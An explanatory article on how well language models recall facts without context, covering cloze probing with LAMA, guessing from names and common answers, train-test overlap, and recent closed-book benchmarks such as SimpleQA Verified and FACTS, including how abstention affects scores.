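# How well language models recall facts without context, and why rare and multi-token entities fail

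## What does it mean to know a fact without context?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Much of that text states facts, and a trained model can often answer questions about them, such as where Dante was born or who directed a film. Parametric knowledge is the set of facts a model can produce from its trained weights alone, with no supporting text in the input. Researchers usually measure it with closed-book question answering, where the model receives a question but no document, search tool or other source. Recall means producing the fact correctly under those conditions.

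To recall a fact without context, a model has to answer from what training left in its weights. If someone instead pastes a biography of Dante into the input and asks for his birthplace, the model only has to find the answer in that text, and a chatbot connected to a search engine does much the same. A single question can make it seem that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, but a second question about the same fact often gets a different result.

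### How a fact gets into the weights

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, often words or parts of words, from a fixed list. The list for BERT, an early Google model, includes "Florence" as one token. A rarer name such as "Alighieri" may be split into three or four tokens, which makes the person a multi-token entity for BERT. The size of the list varies by model. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) compared several models, including BERT, whose list had about 30,000 tokens, and another whose list had about 800,000.

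Pretraining, the long first stage of training, is a prediction exercise over a very large body of text. An autoregressive model such as GPT works from left to right. It treats the probability of a whole text as a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_t p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

When the training text contains "Dante was born in Florence", the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow "in". Training then adjusts the weights (or parameters, the numbers in the network that determine these probabilities) so that "Florence" becomes a little more likely there. A masked model such as BERT learns by filling in blanks instead. Training hides tokens at random positions, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides.

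Nobody enters facts into a language model one by one. Predicting "Florence" after a mention of Dante's birth helps the model predict text, so training favours weights that do this. The model contains no written entry such as "Dante: Florence", so the usual way to find out which facts it knows is to ask it.

### Five ways to ask about Dante

Researchers usually write a simple fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). They can use the same triple to test a model in quite different ways.

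| Test | Dante version | A pass requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze prompt | "Dante was born in ___" | "Florence" ranks first among the candidate tokens |
| Direct question | "Where was Dante born?" | The model writes "Florence" |
| Reverse question | "Which poet was born in Florence in 1265?" | The model writes "Dante" |
| Multiple choice | "Was Dante born in Florence, Lisbon, Vienna or Boston?" | The model picks "Florence" |
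| Open listing | "State everything you know about Dante" | The birthplace turns up in the list |

The cloze prompt is the oldest of these in this line of work. Petroni and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled such a blank correctly. They measured this with precision at one, which is 1 if the right token ranks first and 0 otherwise. This cutoff is strict and arbitrary. For the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence, BERT gave Rome and Florence almost equal probability but ranked Rome first, so it scored zero. The researchers also wrote only one sentence per relation and kept only answers that fit in a single token. Another wording might have drawn out a fact that theirs missed, so they described their scores as a lower bound.

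A cloze prompt can also have true continuations that don't give the answer being tested, such as "Dante was born in the year 1265". A direct question removes that ambiguity, but it only works if the model answers questions, which a model fresh from pretraining may not do.

A model that correctly answers a question about a fact may fail when the question is reversed. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. It identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Models can deduce the reversed fact when the original is in the prompt, so the failure does not seem to be one of logic.

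Multiple-choice tests overstate how much a model can recall. Guessing among four options scores 25% on average, and a model that only loosely associates Dante with Italy can rule out Lisbon, Vienna and Boston. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of this effect by pooling the options of several questions into one list, so that each wrong option was a plausible answer to one of the questions. On a reading test, the strongest model's score fell by 3 percentage points and the weakest model's by 24. That test supplies a passage, so it doesn't measure recall directly, but models can also eliminate options without a passage, and I see no obvious reason why this would help them less in a closed-book test.

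Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used open listing in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. They asked a model to state everything it could about an entity as triples, then repeated the request for each new entity that appeared. By default, the model listed about as many triples for obscure entities as for famous ones, so the prompt had to tie the expected number to the entity's popularity. Open listing can cover more than a fixed set of questions, which, as Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) point out in *GPTKB Studio*, can only reveal knowledge that somebody thought to ask about. They also call the result a lower bound on what the model knows. For example, a list of thirty facts about Dante might leave out Florence only because it stopped at thirty.

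A model may give Einstein's birth date correctly when that is the whole question but get it wrong in a paragraph about his life. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked models the same questions individually and in groups of five. In the groups, accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact requested to 30% on the fifth.

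### From probabilities to an answer

A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a decoding method turns these probabilities into text. The choice of method can determine whether the model is counted as knowing a fact.

Suppose that after "Dante was born in" a weak model gives Rome a probability of 0.40, Florence 0.35 and Ravenna 0.15, with the other 0.10 spread thinly over many places. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, so this model always answers Rome. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, Rome rises to 0.52 and Florence to 0.40, and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

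If we draw eight answers at T = 1, the chance that at least one is Florence is 1 − 0.65⁸, about 97%, and the chance that more than half are Florence is about 11%. The same weights therefore fail under the greedy rule, nearly always pass if one success is enough, and usually fail if a majority is required.

Published criteria for knowing a fact differ. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) sorts facts into four grades. A fact is HighlyKnown if greedy decoding always produces it, MaybeKnown if greedy decoding sometimes does, WeaklyKnown if only sampling ever does, and Unknown if neither method does. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) draws eight answers per question and requires more than half of the gradable ones to be correct.

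Greedy decoding can give the correct answer always or only sometimes, because the prompt can vary. Few-shot prompting places a few solved examples before the real question, such as a question about Petrarch's birthplace followed by "Arezzo". The examples show a model that has had only pretraining what form the answer should take, but they can also change which answer it gives. For that reason, Gekhman and colleagues used ten random sets of four examples per question. Zero-shot prompting gives no examples.

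### Marking the answer

Researchers then have to decide whether the output is right. Exact match compares it with a list of reference answers after normalisation, which means ignoring capital letters, punctuation and articles. If the reference is "Florence", exact match accepts "florence." but rejects "He was born in Florence, Italy". Substring match accepts any output that contains a reference answer, so it accepts the full sentence, but it also accepts the wrong answer "Rome, although some people think Florence". Neither rule accepts "Firenze" unless it is on the reference list.

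A rule such as exact match can score a model's answers much lower than a human reader does. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) scored InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on 301 questions in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. With no examples in the prompt, it got 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment, largely because it answered in sentences.

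Most recent work uses a grading model, a second language model that compares the answer with the reference. It handles "Firenze" and full sentences, but it can also wrongly accept answers that contain confident detail. In the same study, InstructGPT as grader accepted 30 answers that the human judges had rejected, and GPT-4 accepted 9. Calderon and colleagues report 98.2% agreement between newer graders built on Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, though two graders can make the same mistake.

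Some answers are neither right nor wrong. "Italy" is true but too coarse, and "I don't know" is an abstention. Calderon and colleagues leave both out and divide the number of correct answers by the number of correct and incorrect ones. Three answers of Florence, one of Rome and four abstentions would score 0.75 on that formula, and 0.375 if every answer counted. They found that such cases made up under 5% of responses, but a model that abstains often would score much lower if every answer counted.

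### Popularity and the long tail

Dante is an easy case because so much text mentions him. An entity's popularity is how often people mention it or look it up. Researchers often use a stand-in for popularity because counting mentions directly takes heavy computation and many companies do not release their training text. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced the 14,000-question dataset PopQA, uses monthly Wikipedia page views to measure popularity.

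Popularity is very unequal across entities. A common approximation is a power law, in which the number of mentions falls as a fixed power of an entity's popularity rank. In the simplest version, Zipf's law, the entity at rank r gets 1/r as many mentions as the top entity. If the first of 10,000 entities gets 100,000 mentions, the tenth gets 10,000, the thousandth gets 100 and the last gets 10. In this example, the top 1% of entities get 53% of all mentions, and the bottom half get about 7%, roughly 14 each.

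The long tail is the many entities that are rarely mentioned. More training text adds mentions of these entities, but it also lengthens the tail because new documents introduce new obscure names. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) use Zipf's law to explain why reversal failures persist in models trained on trillions of tokens. Even a popular entity can have obscure facts. For example, page views for Dante are a poor guide to how many documents name his grandmother.

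### Stored, guessed or worked out

A model that names Florence as Dante Alighieri's birthplace may have stored the fact or may have guessed. The name looks Italian, and Florence is a common birthplace for Italian poets, so a model with no specific memory of Dante could give the same answer. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of completing "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", which her Swedish-sounding name would suggest anyway. A model can also ignore the subject and guess from the wording of the prompt, an effect that *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) found to be strong in masked models.

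The remaining possibility is that the model infers the fact. It might have stored that Dante held office in Florence and was exiled from it, and conclude that he was probably born there. This is more likely when the model can generate text before answering, which researchers call thinking. Calderon and colleagues switch thinking off when they test whether a fact is encoded. They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the text that originally led up to it, whether or not the model can answer a plain question about it.

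Philosophers mostly agree that a lucky guess is not knowledge, though they disagree about why. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) translates several philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions a language model must meet. One, from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, counts a true belief as knowledge only if it fits with the believer's other beliefs. To know that Dante was born in Florence, the model would have to accept everything that follows from that fact, such as that he was born in Tuscany, and nothing that contradicts it. No finite test can check all of that, so researchers check a small part of it, usually whether the model gives the same answer when the prompt is reworded. A common example of failure is a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but a rephrased version with Hamburg.

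*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) uses a score that credits a model with a fact only if every wording of the prompt produces the right object. The score requires correctness as well as consistency because a baseline that always gave the most common answer for a relation was perfectly consistent but right only 23% of the time. The score still credits a lucky guess that stays the same across wordings, so Saynova and colleagues also exclude answers the model could have guessed from a name or the prompt.

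Calderon and colleagues also require reversal. A model must correctly answer two wordings of the direct question and two of the reverse question, each in a majority of gradable attempts. It is debatable whether the definition should include reversal. Elazar and colleagues left it out because many people share a birthplace, so "Who was born in Florence?" has no single right answer. The reverse question about Dante works only when it adds "poet" and "1265". A model that answers "Florence" to every phrasing of the birthplace question but cannot identify Dante from those clues knows the fact under Elazar and colleagues' 2021 definition, but not under Calderon and colleagues' 2026 definition.

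## Did early models know facts or guess them?

In 2019, a model could count as knowing a fact on much weaker evidence than either of those definitions requires. Most of the research used LAMA (Language Model Analysis), a test that Petroni and colleagues built from sentences with one blank each. The larger version of BERT did best, filling about a third of the blanks correctly on LAMA's biggest part. Researchers debated for the next two years how many of those answers came from stored facts and how many were good guesses.

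### The LAMA test

LAMA took its facts from four sources. Google-RE contains facts that people extracted by hand from Wikipedia, and LAMA used its birthplaces, birth dates and places of death. T-REx matches Wikipedia sentences with triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and supplied 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. ConceptNet covers common sense, for example that birds have feathers. SQuAD is a reading test based on Wikipedia passages, and the researchers rewrote 305 of its questions as cloze prompts.

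Petroni and colleagues kept to single-token answers because a longer answer requires choosing settings for how the model searches through possible continuations, and they worried that these choices would obscure what they wanted to measure. LAMA therefore excluded facts with multi-token answers, such as a birthplace of New York. Models also ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all their vocabularies shared. The score was precision at one, averaged within each relation and then across relations, so a relation with 225 facts counted as much as one with 996.

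BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, was compared with three baselines. The first always gives the relation's most frequent answers, whatever the subject. The second, a relation extractor, is a program that turns sentences into triples, and it was given the Wikipedia sentences that stated the test facts. Its scoring was generous, since it could get credit for finding any triple of the right relation in the sentence, even with the wrong subject or object. The third, DrQA, searched Wikipedia for each question and extracted an answer from the articles it found.

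| Source | Facts | BERT-large | Most frequent answer | System that reads Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 10.5% | 4.4% | 7.6% (relation extractor) |
| T-REx | 34,039 | 32.3% | 22.0% | 33.8% (relation extractor) |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 19.2% | 4.8% | none |
| SQuAD | 305 | 17.4% | none | 37.5% (DrQA) |

BERT-large roughly matched the relation extractor without any text to read, but its scores varied a lot by relation. On T-REx, it got 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as capital cities and 24.3% on many-to-many relations such as shared borders. It got 1.4% on birth dates, slightly worse than always giving the most frequent date.

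Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models might become a "viable alternative" to databases extracted from text, but they also warned that BERT might only have learned which names tend to appear together. That warning deserves more weight than it often got, because a baseline that doesn't use the subject scores 22.0% on T-REx, about ten points below BERT-large.

### Names that give the answer away

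*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) gives examples of BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT with 110 million parameters, apparently guessing an actor's language from their name. The model correctly answered that Jean Marais spoke French, but it answered Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The second answer suggests that the first came from the name too. For three more French-speaking actors, Orane Demazis, Sylvia Lopez and Annick Alane, the model chose Albanian, Spanish and English.

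To measure how much names helped, the researchers deleted questions from LAMA with two filters. The first removed every fact whose answer appears inside the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This removed 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second applied to questions about people. For Jean Marais, for example, the researchers prompted BERT for the language, city or country in which "Jean" is a common name, then did the same for "Marais". They deleted the fact if the right answer was among BERT's top three for either name. This filter removed more than half of the native-language and nationality questions. The researchers called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

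On Google-RE and T-REx together, BERT-base fell from 29.2% on the original questions to 22.3% after the first filter and 20.2% after both. BERT-large fell from 30.6% to 23.0%.

Most of BERT's drop seems to come from losing the names, rather than from the remaining questions being harder. The same paper also tested E-BERT, a modified BERT that receives a vector for each entity, a list of numbers learned from Wikipedia's text and links. The version that gets the vector instead of the name can't use the spelling, and its score hardly moved, from 29.1% to 28.2%.

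However, the name filter would delete the question about Jean Marais's language even if BERT had stored that he spoke French, because "Jean" looks French. The 20.2% is therefore a score on questions where names help less, and BERT may have known some of the deleted facts as well.

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) reported that BERT-base scored 21.8% on the T-REx part of LAMA-UHN, below the 23.8% scored by always giving the most frequent answer.

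### Common answers

Always giving the same answer can score very well, most clearly on LAMA's 975 questions about continents, which have the form "Snowdon is located in ___". Of these, 705 are about places in Antarctica, such as the Bailey Peninsula. A program that always prints "Antarctica" therefore scores 72.3% without knowing anything about the places, while BERT-base scored 25.4%.

In Zhong and colleagues' breakdown, BERT was right on 34.0% of the Antarctic places (about 240) and 3.0% of the rest (8 of 270). The 3.0% probably understates what BERT knew about the other continents. For Snowdon, it answered "Wales", which is true but was marked wrong because the test wanted "Europe". So the 72.3% scored by always answering "Antarctica" greatly overstates knowledge of continents, and BERT's overall 25.4% probably understates it.

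Continents are an extreme case, but other relations are lopsided too. For example, French is the answer to 60% of the native-language questions. Zhong and colleagues also tried a Naive Bayes classifier, which guesses based on how often each word in a subject's name appears with each answer. They trained it on a separate set of Wikidata facts, from which it learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. It got 24.6% of LAMA's T-REx questions right, compared with 31.1% for BERT-base.

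They then split the questions into 10,546 easy ones and 23,493 hard ones. A question was easy if the classifier answered it correctly, or if a copy of BERT did after the researchers scrambled some or all of its weights and retrained it on other facts. BERT-base answered 41.5% of the easy questions and 24.3% of the hard ones correctly.

The 24.3% is probably the best evidence in this literature that BERT stored a fair number of facts, since simple guessing from other facts had failed on all of those questions. But at least one question in the hard set can still be answered from the name alone, since it asks who owns "Apple Store Online".

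*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao et al.) dealt with common answers more directly by introducing WIKI-UNI, a test set in which every answer within a relation has the same number of questions. It has about 70,000 facts and uses the same 41 relations as T-REx. BERT-large scored 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

The distribution of BERT's answers barely changed between LAMA and WIKI-UNI. The five most common correct answers to a relation cover 48% of the questions on average in LAMA and 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT's five most common answers made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI. Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, so that BERT saw, for example, only "[blank] was born in [blank]". In more than half of the relations, its answers with and without the subject had a correlation above 0.6. The researchers concluded that BERT was mostly guessing from the prompt, with moderate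 influence from the subject.

BERT's 16.5% on WIKI-UNI seems too high to be mostly guessing. A model that ignored the subject and gave one fixed answer per relation would score at most about 1.7%, roughly a tenth as much. Some of the difference will come from clues in the subject's name, such as "Apple" in "Apple Watch" or an Italian-sounding name. The drop from LAMA also has a second possible cause. Petroni and colleagues had found that BERT does better on objects that its training text mentions often, and a balanced test gives more weight to less common objects. The experiment can't separate this effect from the loss of lucky guesses.

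Cao and colleagues also tested few-shot prompts, which are common in later work. Putting ten solved examples before each question raised BERT-large's accuracy from 30.4% to 36.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from BERT learning what kind of answer to give, such as a city or a religion. Among candidates of the right kind, the correct answer moved up in the ranking in 33% of cases and down in 31%, about what chance would produce.

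*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists several further objections, including a hypothesis from Dufter and colleagues that BERT does something close to picking the word of the right type that is most similar to the subject.

### Questions instead of blanks

Other work asked models ordinary questions instead of having them fill in blanks. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, used T5, a Google model that writes out its answer and so isn't limited to one token. During pretraining, T5 learns to restore stretches of text that have been removed. The researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on pairs of questions and answers with no documents attached.

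The questions came from three sets. Natural Questions and WebQuestions contain queries that people typed into a search engine, and TriviaQA contains questions from quiz websites. The table gives exact-match scores in percent.

| T5 parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
| 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 |
| 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
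| 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 |

The score rises with every step in size, most steeply on TriviaQA. After extra pretraining on filling in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences, the largest model scored 34.8 on Natural Questions, 40.8 on WebQuestions and 51.0 on TriviaQA. The strongest open-book system in the comparison, which could search for documents, scored 41.5, 42.4 and 57.9. So in early 2020 a model without access to documents came within two points of that system on WebQuestions and within seven on the other two sets.

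Exact match also understated T5's accuracy. Roberts and colleagues read 150 Natural Questions answers that had been marked wrong and found that 62% were actually wrong. Twenty were right but phrased differently, and another twenty were right but missing from the reference list. For one question, T5 named the Kennedy Space Center's launch pad, but the list had only "florida". The answers to another 17 questions depended on when they were asked. After correcting for these problems, they estimated the model's accuracy at 57.8%.

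### Questions the model had already seen

Fine-tuning on question sets creates a problem that LAMA didn't have, because the training data may include the test answers. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked the same three sets for this overlap. Between 58% and 72% of the test answers also occurred as answers in the training data. In a hand-checked sample of 1,000 test questions per set, about 30% had a paraphrase among the training questions. For example, "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" was a test question, and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" was a training question.

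They then split the scores accordingly. The Natural Questions results below include two systems not yet described. One is BART, a model that, like T5, learns by restoring damaged text and can write out answers. The other is a lookup program that only finds the most similar training question and copies its answer.

| System | All questions | Question seen in training | Only the answer seen | Neither seen |
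|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion, extra pretraining | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup program | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Best open-book system | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

BART scored 26.5%, but copying answers from the training questions does equally well. When neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training, BART got almost nothing right. T5 got 9.4% of these questions right, and 22.0% on WebQuestions, so its answers clearly came from something besides the fine-tuning questions.

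The 9.4% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of such facts that T5 had stored, because the questions in the last column tend to have rarer answers. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are likely to appear in both halves of a dataset. The open-book system also does worse on these questions, even though it can search Wikipedia.

The overlap also makes it unclear why bigger T5 models scored higher. They may have kept more facts from pretraining, or been better at memorising the fine-tuning questions and recognising them in new wording. Lewis and colleagues split scores by overlap only for the largest T5, so we can't tell from their results how much each effect contributed.

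### Passages learned but not usable

*Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2021) tested BART on SQuAD without its passages. Copying answers from the training set could help little there, because only about 1% of SQuAD's test questions have a near-copy in it. After fine-tuning on SQuAD's questions and answers, BART got 1.5% of the test questions right, compared with between 23% and 30% on the three popular question sets.

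Each SQuAD question belongs to a known passage, so the researchers could give BART the missing facts. They first trained it on all the passages, then fine-tuned it on questions as before. The score rose to 1.8%.

This alone doesn't show that BART couldn't use what it had learned, because it had learned very little. Wang and colleagues checked how much it had learned with a task they called reciting, in which they blanked out the answers in a passage and had BART restore them, along with the words that followed. After training on all 20,279 passages, BART restored 2.7% of the answers, up from 2.2% before training.

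BART learned much better with fewer passages. After training on 160 passages, it could recite 72.6% of the answers. It then got 6 of the 93 test questions about those passages right (6.5%), while a BART that had never trained on the passages got 4 right.

With 20 passages, BART recited 87.3% and correctly answered 3 of 10 questions. With 547 passages, it recited 66.3% and correctly answered 6.9% of 306 questions. GPT-2, an autoregressive model, did no better in the same setup.

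So BART could reproduce most of the facts in their original sentences but could rarely answer questions about them. The researchers found some support for two explanations. One is that fine-tuning on questions damaged what the model had learned. Its reciting score on the 160 passages fell from 72.6% to 10.9% after fine-tuning. When passages and questions were marked with different labels, so that the model could tell the two tasks apart, the score was 51.4% after fine-tuning.

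The other explanation is that the model has stored the fact but the question doesn't prompt it to recall it. BART had trained on a passage saying that Southern California is often abbreviated to "SoCal", but when asked for the abbreviation it answered "Southern California". After the researchers trained it to write out the relevant passage before answering, it answered this question correctly, and its score on the 160 passages rose from 6.5% to 20.4%.

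These experiments are small, and BART trained on only 653 question-answer pairs in the 160-passage version, so it may have failed partly because it hadn't learned the task well. Still, the gap between reciting and answering is too wide to dismiss. Calderon and colleagues' 2026 test of whether a fact is encoded closely resembles the reciting task.

### What still applies to current models

LAMA's scores and its fill-in-the-blank format are outdated. According to *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024), this format can underestimate what autoregressive models recall. Later researchers wrote questions instead, and some allowed answers of several tokens.

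Guessing from names continued after BERT. Researchers who study where GPT-2 XL stores facts often use a set of 1,209 facts that the model completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues inspected this set in 2024. For 510 of the facts, the model seemed likely to have relied on cues such as names, and 365 had subjects so obscure that the model had probably never memorised those facts.

The researchers also tested GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on invented people, about whom the models could not have stored any facts. They still collected thousands of cases in which a model kept the same answer among its top three for at least five wordings of the prompt. This is a serious problem for any test that treats consistency as a sign of knowledge. An easy control would be to include some invented people in the test and see how often the model answers anyway.

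The Antarctica problem can affect any current test built from database relations, and it is easy to check for. Researchers need to report each relation's score next to the score from always giving its most common answer, or else use the same number of questions for each answer. Searching for prompts that score well can also produce prompts that merely draw out the common answer.

A current model can answer questions without fine-tuning on a question set, so the split that Lewis and colleagues made no longer applies directly. Overlap is still possible, because the pretraining text may contain the test questions and their answers. Wang and colleagues raised this possibility in 2021 for GPT-3's good results on TriviaQA, whose questions come from public websites. A model that has seen a quiz question with its answer does recall the fact, in the sense used here, but its score is then weak evidence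 of how it would do on facts that nobody has turned into a quiz question.

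## How much can current models recall?

The question sets in the last section are too easy for current models. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated, meaning that strong models score too high for the tests to tell them apart. OpenAI released a harder set, SimpleQA, in late 2024. In 2025, Google released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The best closed-book score on it has since risen from 55% to 94%.

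Both companies deliberately picked questions that were hard for earlier models, so neither figure is the share of all facts that a model knows, or even the share it knows of the facts people ask about.

### Picking questions that models fail

Human workers wrote SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, and OpenAI selected ones that were difficult for GPT-4, according to *SimpleQA Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI on how it runs the newer test of that name. One question asks for the exact birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, and another asks which drummer opened a Wahoo's Fish Taco restaurant in Norco, California.

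Haas and colleagues found that some reference answers in the original set were wrong, a third of the questions asked for dates, and 119 asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. To fix these problems, they allowed only one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and checked the answers against other sources. They also gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, and anything from 8,199 to 8,365 now counts as right.

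When choosing which questions to keep, the researchers preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. At the end, they also removed 73 questions that all three had answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as the researchers corrected the answers, then fell to 55.6 because of this final removal.

The choice of filtering models may also have made the test harder for those models and others in their families. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored about four points lower on the new set than on the old one, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored three points higher. GPT-4o was one of the filtering models, and the two Claude models are successors to another. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score hardly changed, although it belongs to the same family as the third filtering model, so the choice of filtering models explains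 at most part of the differences.

### The latest scores, with and without search

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on SimpleQA Verified with 55.3% of answers correct, and GPT-5 got 50.9%. The best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) in that comparison was DeepSeek R1, with 32.7%.

Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page lists a score of 74% for that model, which Google released in February 2026. An Anthropic model from the same month scored 47%. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* page lists 66% for Google's smaller model from May and 48% for an xAI model from July. Both pages list 94% as the best score by any model but don't name that model.

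The rise from 55% to 94% in about a year may not come entirely from better recall of facts in general. The questions are public, and Epoch AI suspects that one Alibaba model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, was trained on them.

FACTS Parametric, a test from Google, guards against this by keeping half of its 2,104 questions private. To build it, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*) started with questions that reflect the interests of many users, selected those on the least common topics, and kept the ones that a group of open models struggled with. They also required that Wikipedia state each answer explicitly. Nearly all developers are thought to train on Wikipedia, so a model that fails one of these questions has probably seen the answer. The score doesn't measure whether the model stored the answer, which Calderon and colleagues' test, WikiProfile, tries to determine.

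The same leaderboard has a separate test, FACTS Search, in which models have to use a search tool. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the 15 models.

| Model | FACTS Parametric (no search) | FACTS Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 |
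| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8 | 67.3 |

Models differ much more without search than with it. Across all 15 models, scores range from 15.8% to 76.4% on the closed-book test and from 60.0% to 83.8% on the search test. GPT-5 mini can recall few of these facts but is only ten points behind GPT-5 when both can search. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led both tests, with 78.9% and 85.6%, according to The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

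The two columns use different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the benefit of search. SimpleQA Verified allows a fairer comparison because the questions stay the same. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools got nearly all of them right, while the best model without tools got 55%. The best score without tools is now close to the score with search, though a typical recent model is still far behind.

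### When a model declines to answer

Some of the differences between models' scores on these tests come from how willing the models are to guess. On SimpleQA Verified in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions, while Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5%. Claude Opus 4 got 19.2% of all questions right, about a third of Gemini's score. But it got 54.1% of the questions it attempted right, almost the same as Gemini's 55.9%.

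This doesn't mean the two models knew equally much. Claude Opus 4 probably attempted the questions it was most likely to get right, and we can't tell from these numbers how it would have done on the rest.

In August 2026, Epoch AI asked models to guess, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 could therefore have scored at most 18%, however many answers it knew.

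Epoch AI tried nine instructions on 12 models and chose one that starts "This is a guessing game, not a test." It says that wrong answers carry no penalty and that an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know", and it ends "Give your single best guess." Among the models Epoch AI reran, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI then retired all scores measured without the instruction, so the gap between 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for the Anthropic model is unlikely to come from refusals.

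The instruction allows lucky guesses, but probably fewer than in the older tests. About 60% of the answers in SimpleQA Verified are exact dates, people's names or numbers, which are harder to guess than a continent or a native language.

Google's official score handles abstention differently. It combines two percentages, the share of all questions that the model gets right and the share of attempted questions that it gets right, in a harmonic mean called the F1 score. If a model attempts *a* of *n* questions and gets *c* right, then

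$$F_1 = \frac{2}{\frac{n}{c} + \frac{a}{c}} = \frac{2c}{n + a}$$

Epoch AI reports plain accuracy, *c*/*n*, because it is easier to interpret. The choice of metric can change which model scores higher. The made-up counts below are for two models on 1,000 questions, where model A always answers and model B often declines. The last column shows model B after it is told to guess, assuming it gets 60 of its 600 extra guesses right.

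| | Model A | Model B | Model B, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 300 | 360 |
| Wrong | 600 | 100 | 640 |
| Declined | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Plain accuracy | 40.0% | 30.0% | 36.0% |
| Correct when attempted | 40.0% | 75.0% | 36.0% |
| F1 | 40.0% | 42.9% | 36.0% |

Model A scores higher on plain accuracy, and model B scores higher on F1. When both models have to guess, model A scores higher on both measures, which is the right result if the aim is to find out which model can recall more facts. Model B would be the better choice if wrong answers are harmful, since it made 100 errors and model A made 600.

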